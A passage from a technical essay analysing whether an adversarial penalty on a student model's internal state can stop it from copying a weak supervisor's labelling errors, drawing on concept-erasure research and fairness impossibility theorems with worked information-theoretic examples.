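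Plain training does not necessarily push a strong student in this direction, since the larger students in Burns and colleagues' experiments copied fewer errors even without early stopping. The penalty adds a pressure to imitate that was weaker or absent in those runs.

### If the student cannot lose the truth

Now suppose that something prevents the student from losing the truth, so that H(Y|Z) = 0. Then H(E|Z) equals H(W|Z), as shown earlier for an adversary that has the truth, and the objective becomes

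(1 − λ) · H(W|Z).

H(W|Z) ranges from 0, for the student that keeps both labels, to 0.722, for the truth-teller. If λ is below 1, the objective is lowest when H(W|Z) is 0, so the student keeps both labels. If λ is above 1, the factor multiplying H(W|Z) is negative, so the student minimises the objective by dropping everything about the weak label that the truth doesn't imply.

At λ = 1 the objective is 0 for all of these students. A student that stores the truth on every example and the weak label on half of them has a fit loss and an adversary loss of 0.361 bits each. These are the ties that Louppe and colleagues expected. Training could stop at any of these students, and the value of the objective would not show which one.

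In this idealized case, the solution jumps from one extreme to the other as λ passes 1, rather than moving gradually between them. Zhao and colleagues prove that the set of attainable points in their plane is convex, because a student that chooses at random between two representations can reach any point on the line between them. The objective is linear on that plane, so a mixture can be optimal only when the students at both ends are optimal too.

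The trainer can create the same threshold by giving the adversary the true label, so that it no longer matters whether the student remembers the truth. The adversary's loss is then H(E|Z,Y), which equals H(W|Z,Y). Since H(W|Z) is at least H(W|Z,Y), the objective is at least (1 − λ) · H(W|Z,Y). When λ is below 1, the minimum is 0, and both the imitator and the student that keeps both reach it. When λ is above 1, the minimum is 0.722(1 − λ), and the truth-teller reaches it. So a penalty on what the student reveals beyond the truth can favour the truth-teller without any further reward, if the penalty outweighs the fit loss.

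### A reward for keeping the truth

If the adversary sees only the student's state, the trainer can instead add a term that penalizes losing the truth. Let μ be its weight, zero or positive. The student now minimizes

H(W|Z) − λ · H(E|Z) + μ · H(Y|Z).

The solution below is derived here and is not a published theorem. It idealizes the set-up by assuming that the adversary and both decoders are perfect, that the student can form any representation, including a randomized one, that the input determines both labels, and that all three terms are averages over the same unlimited supply of examples.

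Let m be the smaller of 1 and μ. The first two terms that the student wants to keep small satisfy

H(W|Z) + μ · H(Y|Z) ≥ m · [H(W|Z) + H(Y|Z)] ≥ m · H(E|Z).

The second step is the earlier inequality H(E|Z) ≤ H(Y|Z) + H(W|Z). Subtracting λ · H(E|Z) from both ends shows that the objective is at least (m − λ) · H(E|Z). With the balanced supervisor H(E|Z) lies between 0 and 0.722, so there are three cases:

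- **λ is below both 1 and μ.** The bound is lowest at 0, when H(E|Z) = 0. Reaching it requires H(W|Z) and H(Y|Z) to be 0 as well, so the student keeps both labels.
- **λ and μ are both above 1.** Here m = 1 and the bound is lowest at 0.722(1 − λ), when Z is independent of E. Losing truth costs more than losing the weak label, so only a student with H(Y|Z) = 0 reaches it. This is the truth-teller.
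- **μ is below 1 and λ is above μ.** Here m = μ and the lowest value is 0.722(μ − λ). Only a student with H(W|Z) = 0 reaches it, which is the imitator.

The next table checks one setting from each case.

| Student | λ = 0.5, μ = 2 | λ = 2, μ = 2 | λ = 2, μ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps both | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| Imitator | 1.083 | 0 | **−1.083** |
| Truth-teller | 0.361 | **−0.722** | −0.722 |
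| Constant | 2.639 | 1.556 | 0.056 |

A strong enough penalty forces the student to give up 0.722 bits of information about either the weak label or the truth, whichever worsens the objective less. Each bit lost about the weak label worsens the objective by 1, and each bit lost about the truth worsens it by μ. If μ = 1 and λ > 1, the truth-teller, the imitator and every student that randomly chooses which label to store achieve the same objective value.

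The first case holds for any supervisor, because the inequality does not depend on how the errors are distributed. The other two hold only if the supervisor's weak label, or the true label, carries no information about E on its own.

The result also shows that with no error penalty (λ = 0) and any positive reward for truth (μ > 0), the student keeps both the weak label and the truth in Z, and a separate output trained on the truth can read it from there. If μ is above 1, raising λ above 1 removes the weak label from Z but adds no truth. If μ is below 1, raising λ above μ removes the truth and leaves the weak label.

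A trainer with few true labels might want a more general reward, for keeping as much of the student's original information as possible. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) bounds what such a student could retain. If a representation is independent of an attribute, its information about the input is at most the input's entropy given that attribute. When the input determines E, the student therefore has to lose at least 0.722 bits about the input, a tiny part of what a long text contains, but the bound doesn't determine which bits. A student can become independent of E by making the supervisor's errors indistinguishable from correctly labelled examples with the same weak label, which loses the true label, or from ones with the same true label, which loses the weak label. A general reward may not favour either.

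*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) tested both kinds of reward. Its method changes a language model's representations in small steps to remove an attribute such as gender. One term rewards keeping information about the task labels, and others reward keeping the original representation. The paper removed gender from representations of short biographies, with and without using labels for the task of identifying each person's profession. Using the labels preserved much more information about professions, and the difference mattered most late in the process, when little more could be removed without damage. If the same holds for weak labels, the reward for keeping information about the truth works best when it uses true labels.

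### The adversary's labels are truth labels

*Deep Concept Removal* (2023) stresses that adversarial removal requires labels for the unwanted concept on at least part of the training data. In fairness research, this requirement is often easy to meet. A company that wants its hiring model to ignore gender may know every applicant's gender, which does not reveal who would be good at the job.

Training an error adversary requires labels for whether each weak label is wrong. Since the weak label is always available, these labels also reveal the truth. The adversary's training set is therefore a set of correctly labelled examples, and the trainer could simply train the student on it. The reward for keeping the truth needs the same labels. So does choosing λ, if the trainer follows Louppe and colleagues and picks the value that does best on an outside measure.

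This objection is strong, but there are replies to it.

There may be too few checked labels to train the student directly, though enough to train a small adversary. But a thousand checked examples from the balanced supervisor contain only about 200 errors. The language model that Marks probed has a state of 5,120 dimensions, and in that many dimensions a linear classifier can fit almost any yes/no labelling of a thousand points. An adversary of that size could therefore classify all its training examples perfectly without learning anything general about errors, and the penalty would then push the student in an arbitrary direction. The trainer would have to restrict the adversary severely, which would make it miss more of the information about errors.

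A better reply is that the penalty could help when the examples people can check differ from the ones that matter. People can check short programs but not a million lines of code. A student trained directly on a few correct labels could still switch to the supervisor's answer where nobody can check. If the penalty teaches the student not to track the supervisor's mistakes on short programs, the student may carry this over to long ones. Later layers cannot copy the supervisor's errors if the student's internal state no longer contains the weak label.

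But the reply depends on the penalty generalizing in this way. *Deep Concept Removal* warns that adversarial methods censor a concept within one distribution, with no guarantee outside it. Supervisors probably also make different mistakes on cases that are hard to check. And using the labels directly benefits from generalization too. The truth probes that Mallen and colleagues trained on easy questions closed about three quarters of the gap on hard ones.

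### Learning when to trust the supervisor

Checked labels can instead be used to predict the supervisor's errors and remove them from the training set. On yes/no tasks, if a model predicts E and the trainer reverses every weak label it flags, the corrected labels are wrong exactly where the model's predictions are wrong. A predictor that is wrong on 10% of examples therefore raises the accuracy of the balanced supervisor's labels from 80% to 90%.

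An error adversary that reaches this accuracy from the student's state would be such a predictor. The penalty trains the student to remove the information that makes the correction possible.

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi use an error predictor to filter weak labels. They train a small network to predict whether the weak model's answer is correct from the model's internal state at the last token of that answer. The training labels come from a benchmark with known answers. They then apply the network to other benchmarks with the same format, without further labels, and train the strong student only on the weak answers with the highest scores.

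For multiple-choice questions, they trained the network on one large exam benchmark and filtered the answers on five others, where 98% of the answers that passed the filter were correct. They then measured each student's gain in accuracy as a percentage of its gain from the same number of correct labels. This percentage differs from the performance gap recovered because its baseline is the untrained student instead of the supervisor. Across eight students, it ranged from 93% to 114% with filtered labels and from 12% to 91% with unfiltered labels. Training on filtered labels was statistically indistinguishable from training on correct labels for five students, better for one and worse for two.

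On mathematics problems, the students obtained between 89% and 92%. One of the supervisors had under 5% accuracy on the kind of competition problem used in the final test.

Results on chess puzzles were more mixed. All students from one model family did about as well as with correct labels, or better, but the two largest from the other family reached only 76% and 78%, even though the puzzles came from the same collection as the checked ones.

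Some of the filter's benefit doesn't come from removing errors. The filter favours easy chess puzzles, and choosing random puzzles of the same difficulty gave smaller students part of the same advantage, but gave the two largest none. Replacing the few wrong labels that passed the filter with the official answers made the students slightly worse, apparently because some of the moves marked wrong were good. So E can be unreliable when the answer key is incomplete, and an error adversary would have the same problem.

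*Trust Functions* also shows how many checked labels a trainer needs to control the error rate. The trainer looks at a set of checked examples above a given trust score and adds a margin to the observed share of errors. With n checked examples above the threshold and a 5% risk of being wrong, the margin is √(ln 20 / 2n), which is 5.5 percentage points for n = 500. In the team's demonstration, a limit of 10% errors left 16.1% of the weak labels. (The formula covers a single threshold chosen in advance, and a trainer who tries many thresholds needs a larger margin.)

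The filter only partly avoids the circularity because it needs a labelled benchmark from a related task, which the team lists as a limitation. Its predictions also became less reliable when the task format changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. Human supervisors also have no internal state for the network to read. The trainer could train the error predictor on the student's state instead, which would make it an error adversary without the penalty.

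For a fixed number of checked labels, the published evidence favours this use over the adversary. The labels then improve what the student learns from, and the trainer benefits without having to win a game against the student.

### What happens in actual training

The analysis of the four students assumes an adversary that always replies perfectly. A real adversary may be too simple to do this, or it may lag behind the student.

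With the balanced supervisor, a linear adversary cannot improve on 0.722 bits, even when the state holds both labels as separate coordinates. The student that keeps both labels therefore has the same objective value as the imitator, −0.722λ, when μ = 0, and a higher value at every λ when μ is positive. The threshold at λ = 1 disappears, and the penalty does not affect which of the two is favoured.

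A lagging adversary can make the student switch back and forth between encodings of E without removing any information about it. Suppose the adversary has learned to read E from one coordinate of the state and gives the correct value a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.15 bits. If the student reverses the sign of that coordinate, and its later layers adjust, the adversary gives the correct value a probability of only 0.1 and its loss rises to 3.32 bits. The state contains the same information as before, but the adversary's loss is more than four times the 0.722 bits that true independence would produce. The adversary then relearns the code, and the student can reverse it again. An adversary loss well above 0.722 bits is a sign of this, since the adversary would do better by ignoring the state.

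*Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (2019) compares the usual game with a version that rewards the representation for making the adversary uncertain instead of wrong. Reversing the code doesn't help under this rule, because an adversary that predicts 10% is as certain as one that predicts 90%. For the supervisor's errors, the trainer would have to change the target from 50%, the point of greatest uncertainty, to 20%, the base rate that an uninformed adversary should predict.

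Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, measured how much a training adversary can miss. They trained small networks to predict a Twitter message's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user, while an adversary tried to predict the writer's race, gender or age from the network's state. The data were balanced for each attribute, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. During training the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50% and stayed there, so the attribute appeared to have been removed.

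They then froze the network and trained a new classifier, the *attacker*, on its states, using the same architecture and data as the adversary. For race in the sentiment task, the attacker reached 56.0%, compared with 49.0% for the adversary. On messages not used in the adversarial training, the attacker reached 59.7%. In the other three pairings of task and attribute, it reached between 57.3% and 63.1%. Attackers on networks trained without an adversary had reached between 59.4% and 71.5%, so the adversary removed some of the information but far from all of it.

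Attackers also succeeded on the examples used in the adversarial training, so overfitting does not explain their success. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, larger values of λ and groups of adversaries trained together. Five adversaries reduced the attacker's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the network never learned its main task. Main-task accuracy also stayed at 50% when λ was above 5.

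A collapse of this kind resembles the constant student. With the balanced supervisor, the constant student's objective is 1 − 0.722λ. When λ exceeds 1.39, this is lower than the objective of a student that keeps both labels. The imitator's objective is lower still, but a network can collapse without learning anything. A large λ may therefore make a student collapse before it reaches the solution that the theory favours.

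Weak labels are probably a harder case than these tweets. Elazar and Goldberg chose tasks with no inherent link to the author's race, gender or age, so the main loss did little to make the network retain those attributes. A strong student, however, may represent both the weak label, which the fit loss rewards it for predicting, and the truth, which it learned in pretraining.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that the combined objective can favour the wrong network even when the right one is available. In their example, a network represents a person's profession and gender as two separate coordinates and projects them onto one line. One possible projection uses only profession, while another also uses some gender. Both predict profession perfectly, and an adversary guesses gender with 50% accuracy from either, but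 the second separates the professions by a wider margin, so training favours it. The theorem covers only linear layers on a fixed representation, with a loss that rewards wide margins.

Kumar and colleagues' experiments drop these restrictions. One task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept to remove was the presence of negation words such as "nobody", which occur more often in contradictions. Adversarial training reduced the classifier's reliance on negation but did not eliminate it. On two Twitter datasets it made no significant difference. When they started from a classifier that did not use negation, adversarial training made it start using it.

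The same paper disputes how Elazar and Goldberg judge success. A state can contain an attribute that the classifier never uses, so an attacker's success does not prove that the attribute affects the answers. This also matters for an error penalty, because a student that keeps both the weak and the true labels reveals the errors completely but may still be the most useful student.

More recent methods have not eliminated the problem. Akbari and colleagues attacked several earlier methods, including adversarial training, with a range of nonlinear classifiers. On a fine-tuned version of the language model BERT, even the most effective earlier method left the hidden attribute predictable with accuracy 12 to 14 points above chance, depending on the dataset. Their own method does not train an adversary. It uses a directly computable formula to measure the strongest relationships between the state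 and the attribute that smooth functions can capture, and reduces them step by step. With this method, the attackers' accuracy was close to chance.

The loss of task accuracy depended on the model. When Akbari and colleagues used the profession labels, removing gender from the representations of a larger model, DeepSeek, reduced accuracy on professions only slightly. The loss grew when they made the attribute more unevenly distributed across the task's classes. Training an error penalty on whichever examples were easiest to check may therefore reduce accuracy more, if errors in that sample are unevenly distributed across classes.

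The choice of labels matters more as removal improves. If the trainer uses a removal method to remove E while preserving the weak label, the student gets closer to being an imitator as removal gets closer to perfect.

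## Impossibility results for fair representations, applied to weak labels

Fairness researchers have proved that a predictor which reveals nothing about a person's group must sometimes make a minimum number of mistakes, however it is trained. These results also apply to weak labels, because an error penalty pushes a model to hide one variable while it predicts another. But the minimum depends on which mistakes the supervisor makes, and it is zero for the balanced supervisor, so the results do not prove the conflict in general without a premise about what the student keeps.

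### Demographic parity and the base-rate gap

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives the invented example of a bank with 8,000 mortgage applications, too many for its staff to examine, so a model preselects the applicants who seem likely to repay on time. The bank's records cover 6,000 experienced workers, of whom 2,000 repaid on time, and 2,000 young workers, of whom 200 did.

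The *base rate* of a group is the share of its members whose target label is 1, meaning they repaid on time. It is 33.3% for the experienced workers and 10% for the young ones, so the *base-rate gap*, the difference between the two, is 23.3 percentage points. The model satisfies demographic parity if it preselects the same share of each group. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would preselect each group at its base rate, so its preselection rates would differ by the base-rate gap.

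Suppose the bank requires parity and the model is still perfect for the experienced workers. It preselects a third of them, so it must also preselect a third of the young workers, about 667 people. At most 200 of these will repay, so the model is wrong about at least 467 young workers, or 23.3% of the group. If the model is perfect for the young workers instead, it can preselect only 10% of the experienced ones. It then turns away 1,400 people who would have repaid, or 23.3% of all experienced workers.

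### The theorem and its proof

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that no model can do better than this. Let A be the group (0 or 1), T the target label and S the model's answer. Write r₀ and r₁ for the two base rates, s₀ and s₁ for the share of each group that gets the answer 1, and err₀ and err₁ for the share of each group on which S differs from T. If the model satisfies parity, so that s₀ = s₁, then

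err₀ + err₁ ≥ |r₀ − r₁|.

The proof starts with a single group. Each member whose answer matches their label adds equally to the share of yes answers and the share of yes labels. Only members whose answers don't match their labels can make the two shares differ, and each changes the difference by at most one person's share of the group. So within a group, r and s differ by at most that group's error rate.

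Now split the base-rate gap into three parts:

r₀ − r₁ = (r₀ − s₀) + (s₀ − s₁) + (s₁ − r₁).

The first part is at most err₀ in size and the last at most err₁. Parity makes the middle part zero, which gives the theorem. If parity holds only approximately, the middle part stays in the sum, and the same argument gives

err₀ + err₁ ≥ |r₀ − r₁| − |s₀ − s₁|.

The last term is the *parity gap*. Each point of parity gap that the trainer accepts lowers the minimum total error by one point.

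The bound adds the two error rates without weighting them by group size. In the mortgage case, both ways of reaching parity have the same total, 23.3 points, but one produces 467 wrong decisions and the other 1,400. Parity therefore causes the fewest wrong decisions when the errors fall on the smaller group, which with weak labels is normally the mislabelled examples.

An error adversary usually reads the internal state, so it needs a slightly different version of the bound. Zhao and colleagues' *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* replaces the parity gap in the bound with the *total variation distance* between the two groups' representations. This is the largest difference that any rule for flagging examples can produce between the shares it flags in the two groups. If the best rule flags 30% of group 1 and 20% of group 0, the distance is 0.1. The model's answer is one such rule,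 so its parity gap can't exceed the distance, and a representation that is independent of A gives parity to every answer computed from it. A trainer measures only the distance that one particular adversary finds. If that adversary is weak, the true distance may be larger, and the bound lower, than the trainer thinks.

### The cost of parity on census data

Zhao and Gordon tested the trade-off on the Adult dataset, which describes people in the 1994 US census, with 30,162 people for training and 15,060 for testing. The target is whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year, and the variable to hide is gender. The base rate is 0.310 for men and 0.113 for women, and 67.3% of the people are men. A network with three hidden layers predicts income, while an adversary with one hidden layer of 50 units predicts gender from the network's last hidden layer. They varied only the weight on the adversary's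 loss.

| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' errors | Parity gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adversary | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.190 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 |

The overall error rose from 0.157 to 0.201 as the parity gap fell from 0.189 to 0.028. The theory predicts an increase, but the theorem explains little of its size. At the largest weight, the theorem's lower bound on the summed error is 0.197 − 0.028 = 0.169, less than half of the 0.360 that the network reached.

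Most of the increase in error also came after most of the parity gap was gone. A weight of 5 removed most of the gap and added 0.9 points of overall error. Going from 5 to 50 added another 3.5 points but changed the parity gap, and with it the bound, by only 0.004. A network that always predicted the lower income would satisfy parity exactly and have an overall error of 0.246, and the largest weight raised the error about halfway to that level. This looks more like the collapse that Elazar and Goldberg saw at high penalty weights than like an increase in error that parity requires.

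### Mislabelled examples as the protected group

To apply the theorem to weak labels, treat the mislabelled examples as one group and the correctly labelled ones as the other.

| Fairness | Weak labels |
| --- | --- |
| Group A | Error indicator E |
| Target label T | Weak label W |
| Model's answer | Student's answer S |
| Error rate in a group | How often the student departs from the weak label, among mislabelled or among correctly labelled examples |
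| Demographic parity | The student says yes equally often on mislabelled and correctly labelled examples |
| Base-rate gap | The difference in how often the weak label is 1 between mislabelled and correctly labelled examples |

With the balanced supervisor, the weak label is 1 in half of the errors and half of the correct cases. The base-rate gap is zero, so the theorem imposes no constraint, and the imitator satisfies parity while matching every weak label.

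The result changes if the supervisor errs more often in one direction. Let the *lopsided supervisor* mislabel 30% of true negatives and 10% of true positives, with both classes equally common:

| | W = 0 | W = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Y = 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Y = 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The error rate is still 20%, but the weak label is 1 in 0.15/0.20 = 75% of the errors and in 0.45/0.80 = 56.25% of the correct cases, so the base-rate gap is 0.1875. If a student's answers are independent of E, the rates at which it disagrees with the weak label on the errors and on the correct cases must add up to at least 0.1875.

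The number of weak labels the student contradicts depends on whether it contradicts correct labels or wrong ones. Contradicting 18.75% of the correct labels would affect 15% of all examples, but contradicting 18.75% of the wrong ones affects only 0.2 × 0.1875 = 3.75%. The student that contradicts the fewest labels predicts no on a quarter of the examples where the supervisor wrongly predicted yes, and repeats the weak label everywhere else. It then predicts yes on 56.25% of both the correctly and the incorrectly labeled examples. It corrects 3.75 of the supervisor's 20 percentage points of error and copies the other 16.25, so it still mostly imitates the supervisor.

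Hiding the errors in this way requires the student to detect some of them. An adversary that reads an earlier layer, before the student has replaced the wrong answers, might still detect the errors.

When the supervisor is wrong less than half the time, the smallest possible disagreement with the weak labels is the supervisor's error rate times the base-rate gap. The gap can't exceed 1, so the theorem never requires a student to disagree with more weak labels than the supervisor got wrong, though the minimum can come close to that number. In the earlier case, where one example in ten has the true label 0 and the supervisor gets 20% of each class wrong, the weak label is 1 in 10% of the errors and 90% of the correct cases. The gap is 0.8, so the student with the least disagreement departs from 16% of the weak labels, all of them wrong, and is much closer to the truth-teller than to the imitator.

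Parity does not reliably favour the truth-teller either. With the lopsided supervisor, the truth-teller outputs yes on 25% of the supervisor's errors (0.05/0.20) and on 56.25% of the cases the supervisor labels correctly, a parity gap of 0.3125. Its outputs carry 0.047 bits of information about the errors, compared with 0.018 for the imitator's. The truth-teller also fits the weak labels worse, so the combined objective ranks it below the imitator at every penalty weight.

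The imitator satisfies parity when the supervisor's yes and no labels are equally likely to be wrong, and the truth-teller satisfies it when the supervisor errs equally often on true yeses and true noes. The balanced supervisor meets both conditions, the lopsided one meets neither, and the supervisor with one true negative in ten meets only the second. A trainer can estimate all these error rates from a sample of checked labels before training.

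Zhao and Gordon suggest weighting the training examples so that the base rates match, to remove the loss of accuracy that parity causes. This would let a bank make its model fair with less loss of accuracy. With weak labels, it would let a model that imitates the labels satisfy parity with no loss of accuracy, since equal base rates mean that W no longer carries any information about E.

Zhao and Gordon also show that hiding the group helps to equalize the model's error rates across the two groups, provided that the best prediction from a given representation is nearly the same in both. Equal error rates are desirable in lending, but under the same translation they would mean that the student disagrees with the weak label as often when the label is right as when it is wrong. If 20% of the weak labels are wrong, such a student adds four new errors for each one it corrects, so it can't outperform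 its supervisor. The truth-teller avoids this because it doesn't meet Zhao and Gordon's condition at all. The weak label equals the truth on correctly labelled examples and is the opposite of the truth on mislabelled ones.

### The information plane

The theorem is stated in terms of wrong answers, but information in bits is closer to what the penalty measures. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* places each representation Z in a plane, with I(T;Z) on the horizontal axis and I(A;Z) on the vertical axis. If the input determines both T and A, as Zhao and colleagues assume for their main results, all points lie in a rectangle with width H(T) and height H(A).

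The constant student is at the bottom left corner, and the ideal corner is at the bottom right. A representation at the top right has full information about both variables, for example when Z is a copy of the input. A representation at the top left has full information about the hidden variable and none about the target. The bottom left and top right corners are always achievable, but the other two may not be.

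The attainable points form a convex set because a student can choose at random between two representations Z₀ and Z₁. If it keeps Z₀ with probability u and stores which one it kept, the stored pair contains u · I(T;Z₀) + (1 − u) · I(T;Z₁) bits about the target, and the same formula holds for A. If the choice isn't stored, the representation generally contains less information than this average.

Whether a representation can reach the ideal corner depends on how T and A are related. If they are the same variable, hiding one hides the other, and a representation that reveals nothing about A has no information about T. If they are independent, Z = T reaches the corner. For the cases in between, Zhao and colleagues prove that the most a representation can know about T while it is independent of A is

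H(T) − (base-rate gap) · H(A).

In each state of Z, T is either 1 for both groups, 0 for both groups, or dependent on the group. When the base rates differ, states of the third type must exist, and their total probability must be at least the base-rate gap. Since Z is independent of A, seeing such a state doesn't help identify the example's group, so all of the uncertainty H(A) remains. The ideal corner is therefore achievable exactly when the base-rate gap is zero.

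The next table shows where the students from the earlier sections fall on the plane, with W as the target and E as the variable to hide. Each entry gives bits of information about W, then bits about E.

| Student | Balanced supervisor | Lopsided supervisor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Imitator | 1, 0 | 0.971, 0.018 |
| Truth-teller | 0.278, 0 | 0.296, 0.047 |
| Keeps both | 1, 0.722 | 0.971, 0.722 |
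| Best fit that is independent of E | 1, 0 | 0.836, 0 |

For the balanced supervisor, the imitator is again at the ideal corner, and the student that keeps both labels is at the top right. A representation that stores only E reaches the top left corner, because E is independent of W. All four corners are attainable, so by convexity the whole rectangle is, and there is no unavoidable trade-off between the two quantities.

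Zhao and colleagues describe the top left corner as uninteresting for their applications, which is reasonable when the hidden variable is gender. With weak labels, it is the most useful place on the plane, because a representation that stores both E and the weak label determines the true label of every example.

For the lopsided supervisor, the student in the last row loses 0.135 bits of fit (0.1875 × 0.722). It is the parity student from before that loses the least fit, now with calibrated confidence. It gives a certain yes on 56.25% of examples and a certain no on 25%, and on the remaining 18.75% it gives an 80% probability that the weak label is no. The imitator fits perfectly but incurs a penalty of 0.018λ, so its combined objective is lower than this student's unless λ is above about 7.6. Some student between the two might do better than either.

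Zhao and colleagues also derive a test that certifies a representation as *suboptimal*, meaning that another one carries more information about the target for the same leakage, or leaks less for the same information about the target. The test adds two ratios: the information revealed about A relative to I(A;T), and the information missing about T relative to the base-rate gap times H(A). If the sum is above 1, a better representation exists. Applied to the lopsided supervisor, the test certifies the truth-teller as suboptimal by a wide margin. This result is correct for the plane, but the plane is the wrong way to judge students because its horizontal axis measures agreement with the supervisor, not with the truth.

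On the Adult data, Zhao and colleagues found that every representation they tried was far from the frontier. A representation independent of gender could in principle carry up to 0.628 bits about income. An ordinary network's representation carried 0.216 bits about income and 0.092 about gender, and an adversarially trained one carried 0.202 and 0.068. Adversarial training therefore removed about a quarter of the information about gender, with a small loss of information about income. Some of the distance to the frontier arises because the frontier assumes that the input determines income. Census answers surely don't, so the frontier is too optimistic for this dataset.

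### Numerical labels

Many supervisors give scores instead of yes/no answers, which can reverse the choice between imitator and truth-teller. For numerical targets, Zhao and colleagues measure what a representation captures by the variance it explains instead of in bits. They show that a representation that explains none of the variance of A must leave at least a fraction ρ² of the variance of T unexplained, where ρ is the correlation between A and T.

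Suppose that a supervisor's score W is the true score Y plus a mistake N that is independent of Y. If Y has a variance of 4 and N a variance of 1, then W has a variance of 5, and the squared correlation ρ² between W and N is 1/5. A student whose output carries no information about N therefore has a squared error on the weak scores of at least 1/5 × 5 = 1. A student that reports Y reaches this minimum, because its error is N. A student that reports W fits the weak scores perfectly, but its output is informative about N, because a high score is probably too high. If the penalty for this information is large enough, the student that reports Y has the lower total loss.

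Suppose instead that W is the average true score of all the answers that the supervisor can't tell apart. The mistakes then average zero at every value of W, so W doesn't predict their direction, and the imitator is again at the ideal corner. A weak model trained on correct scores with squared error tends towards this second kind, because the average is its best prediction. A person who adds random slips to a sound judgement is closer to the first. The calculation suggests that experiments with a small model as the supervisor could make an error penalty look worse than it would be with some human supervisors, although human mistakes are rarely just random slips.

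### Where the comparison with fairness is loose

Unlike a person's gender, E changes whenever a trainer corrects some of the weak labels. More importantly, W and E together determine the truth, Y. A network that predicts income and hides gender can still hold any other fact about the person that is unrelated to gender, but a student that has learned W completely and hides E can't hold any information about Y beyond what W implies. The fairness theorems don't describe this limitation because they don't include a third variable determined by the first two.

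The theorem also limits only how well answers can match the weak labels. It sets no limit for the balanced supervisor because it does not require the answers to match the truth. The decoding bound applies to every supervisor, but only for representations from which an observer can also read the truth. For the lopsided supervisor, if a representation is independent of E and the truth is fully readable from it, at least 20% of the weak labels must be unreadable. The theorem alone requires only 3.75%. The two results are consistent, since the parity student with the lowest error on the weak labels has an error of 3.75% on them and 16.25% on the truth, which add up to the 20% that the decoding bound requires.

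In fairness work, the target is usually what the trainer wants to predict, so fitting it less well means lower accuracy. With weak labels, a student that fits less well may only be leaving out the labels' mistakes, as does the student that satisfies parity with the smallest loss of fit. Finding out how far this holds in general requires measuring accuracy with unbiased labels.

Parity also loses a practical advantage when applied to weak labels. Bargh and colleagues explain that officials and auditors often rely on it because it requires no verified outcomes. For example, someone can check whether a bank preselects the same share of each group without knowing who would have repaid. But computing E requires verified outcomes, so a trainer who can check parity with respect to E already has the labels for a stricter test.

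### Independence from errors, with and without the truth

One stricter test is equalized odds, which requires parity among people with the same true outcome. Bargh and colleagues work out when a yes/no classifier can satisfy it together with parity. Let u be the share of true positives that get the answer yes and f the share of true negatives that do. Under equalized odds, both groups have the same u and the same f, so a group with base rate r gets the answer yes at a rate of r · u + (1 − r) · f. Subtracting this rate for one group from the rate for the other gives

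parity gap = (r₀ − r₁) · (u − f), ignoring the sign.

This is zero only if the base rates are equal or u equals f. When u equals f, the classifier predicts positive at the same rate for examples that are actually positive and examples that are actually negative, so it does no better than chance.

In the mortgage example, a model that preselects 70% of those who will repay and 30% of those who won't, in both groups, satisfies equalized odds, but it preselects 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young ones. A model that preselects a random 30% of everybody satisfies equalized odds and preselects both groups at the same rate, but it is useless. A third model preselects 30% of each group, including 70% of those who will repay, but it also preselects 10% of the experienced workers who won't repay and 26% of the young workers who won't.

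With weak labels, equalized odds has two versions, one that holds the truth fixed and one that holds the weak label fixed. The table shows which conditions each student's answers meet.

| Answers independent of E | Imitator, balanced | Truth-teller, balanced | Imitator, lopsided | Truth-teller, lopsided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall (parity) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Given the truth | No | Yes | No | Yes |
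| Given the weak label | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Parity treats the two students alike for both supervisors, so only the conditions that hold a label fixed tell them apart.

A trainer might impose both parity and independence given the truth as a double precaution. This works for the balanced supervisor, because Y is 1 in half of the errors and half of the correct cases, so the truth-teller meets both conditions. For the lopsided supervisor, Y is 1 in 25% of the errors and 56.25% of the correct cases. By the result of Bargh and colleagues, a student that meets both conditions must then answer yes equally often whatever the truth is. Its answers are independent of the pair (Y, E), and so of W as well, which makes them as uninformative as the constant student's. A small imbalance does less harm, since the truth-teller's parity gap is the difference between the two base rates of Y. But two penalties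 with large weights would still push the student towards useless answers whenever that difference isn't zero.

If only one condition is imposed, independence given the truth is the better choice. Zhao and colleagues impose it by training two adversaries, one on each class of the target label, instead of a single adversary on all examples. They prove that if a representation is independent of the group within each class, the lower bound on the summed errors disappears, and no classifier that uses the representation has a larger parity gap than a perfect predictor.

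Zhao and colleagues compared their method with others on the Adult data and on a set of criminal defendants. The task for the defendants is to predict who will reoffend within two years, and the base rates are 0.400 for white defendants and 0.529 for black defendants. Their method narrowed the differences between the groups on both datasets. On the defendants, where the two outcomes are about equally common, it lost less accuracy than the other fair methods. On the Adult data, where only a quarter of people have the higher income, it had a higher summed error, which they attribute to a loss function that gives both outcomes equal weight.

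For weak labels, the true label has to define the two classes. One adversary would be trained only on true noes, where E equals W, and the other only on true yeses, where E is the opposite of W. Neither has to compute an exclusive-or, so even linear adversaries could detect an imitator. But the checked labels now have to be split between two adversaries. With the lopsided supervisor, a thousand checked examples would give the adversary for true yeses only about 50 errors to learn from.

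## Whether losing fit to weak labels means losing accuracy on the truth

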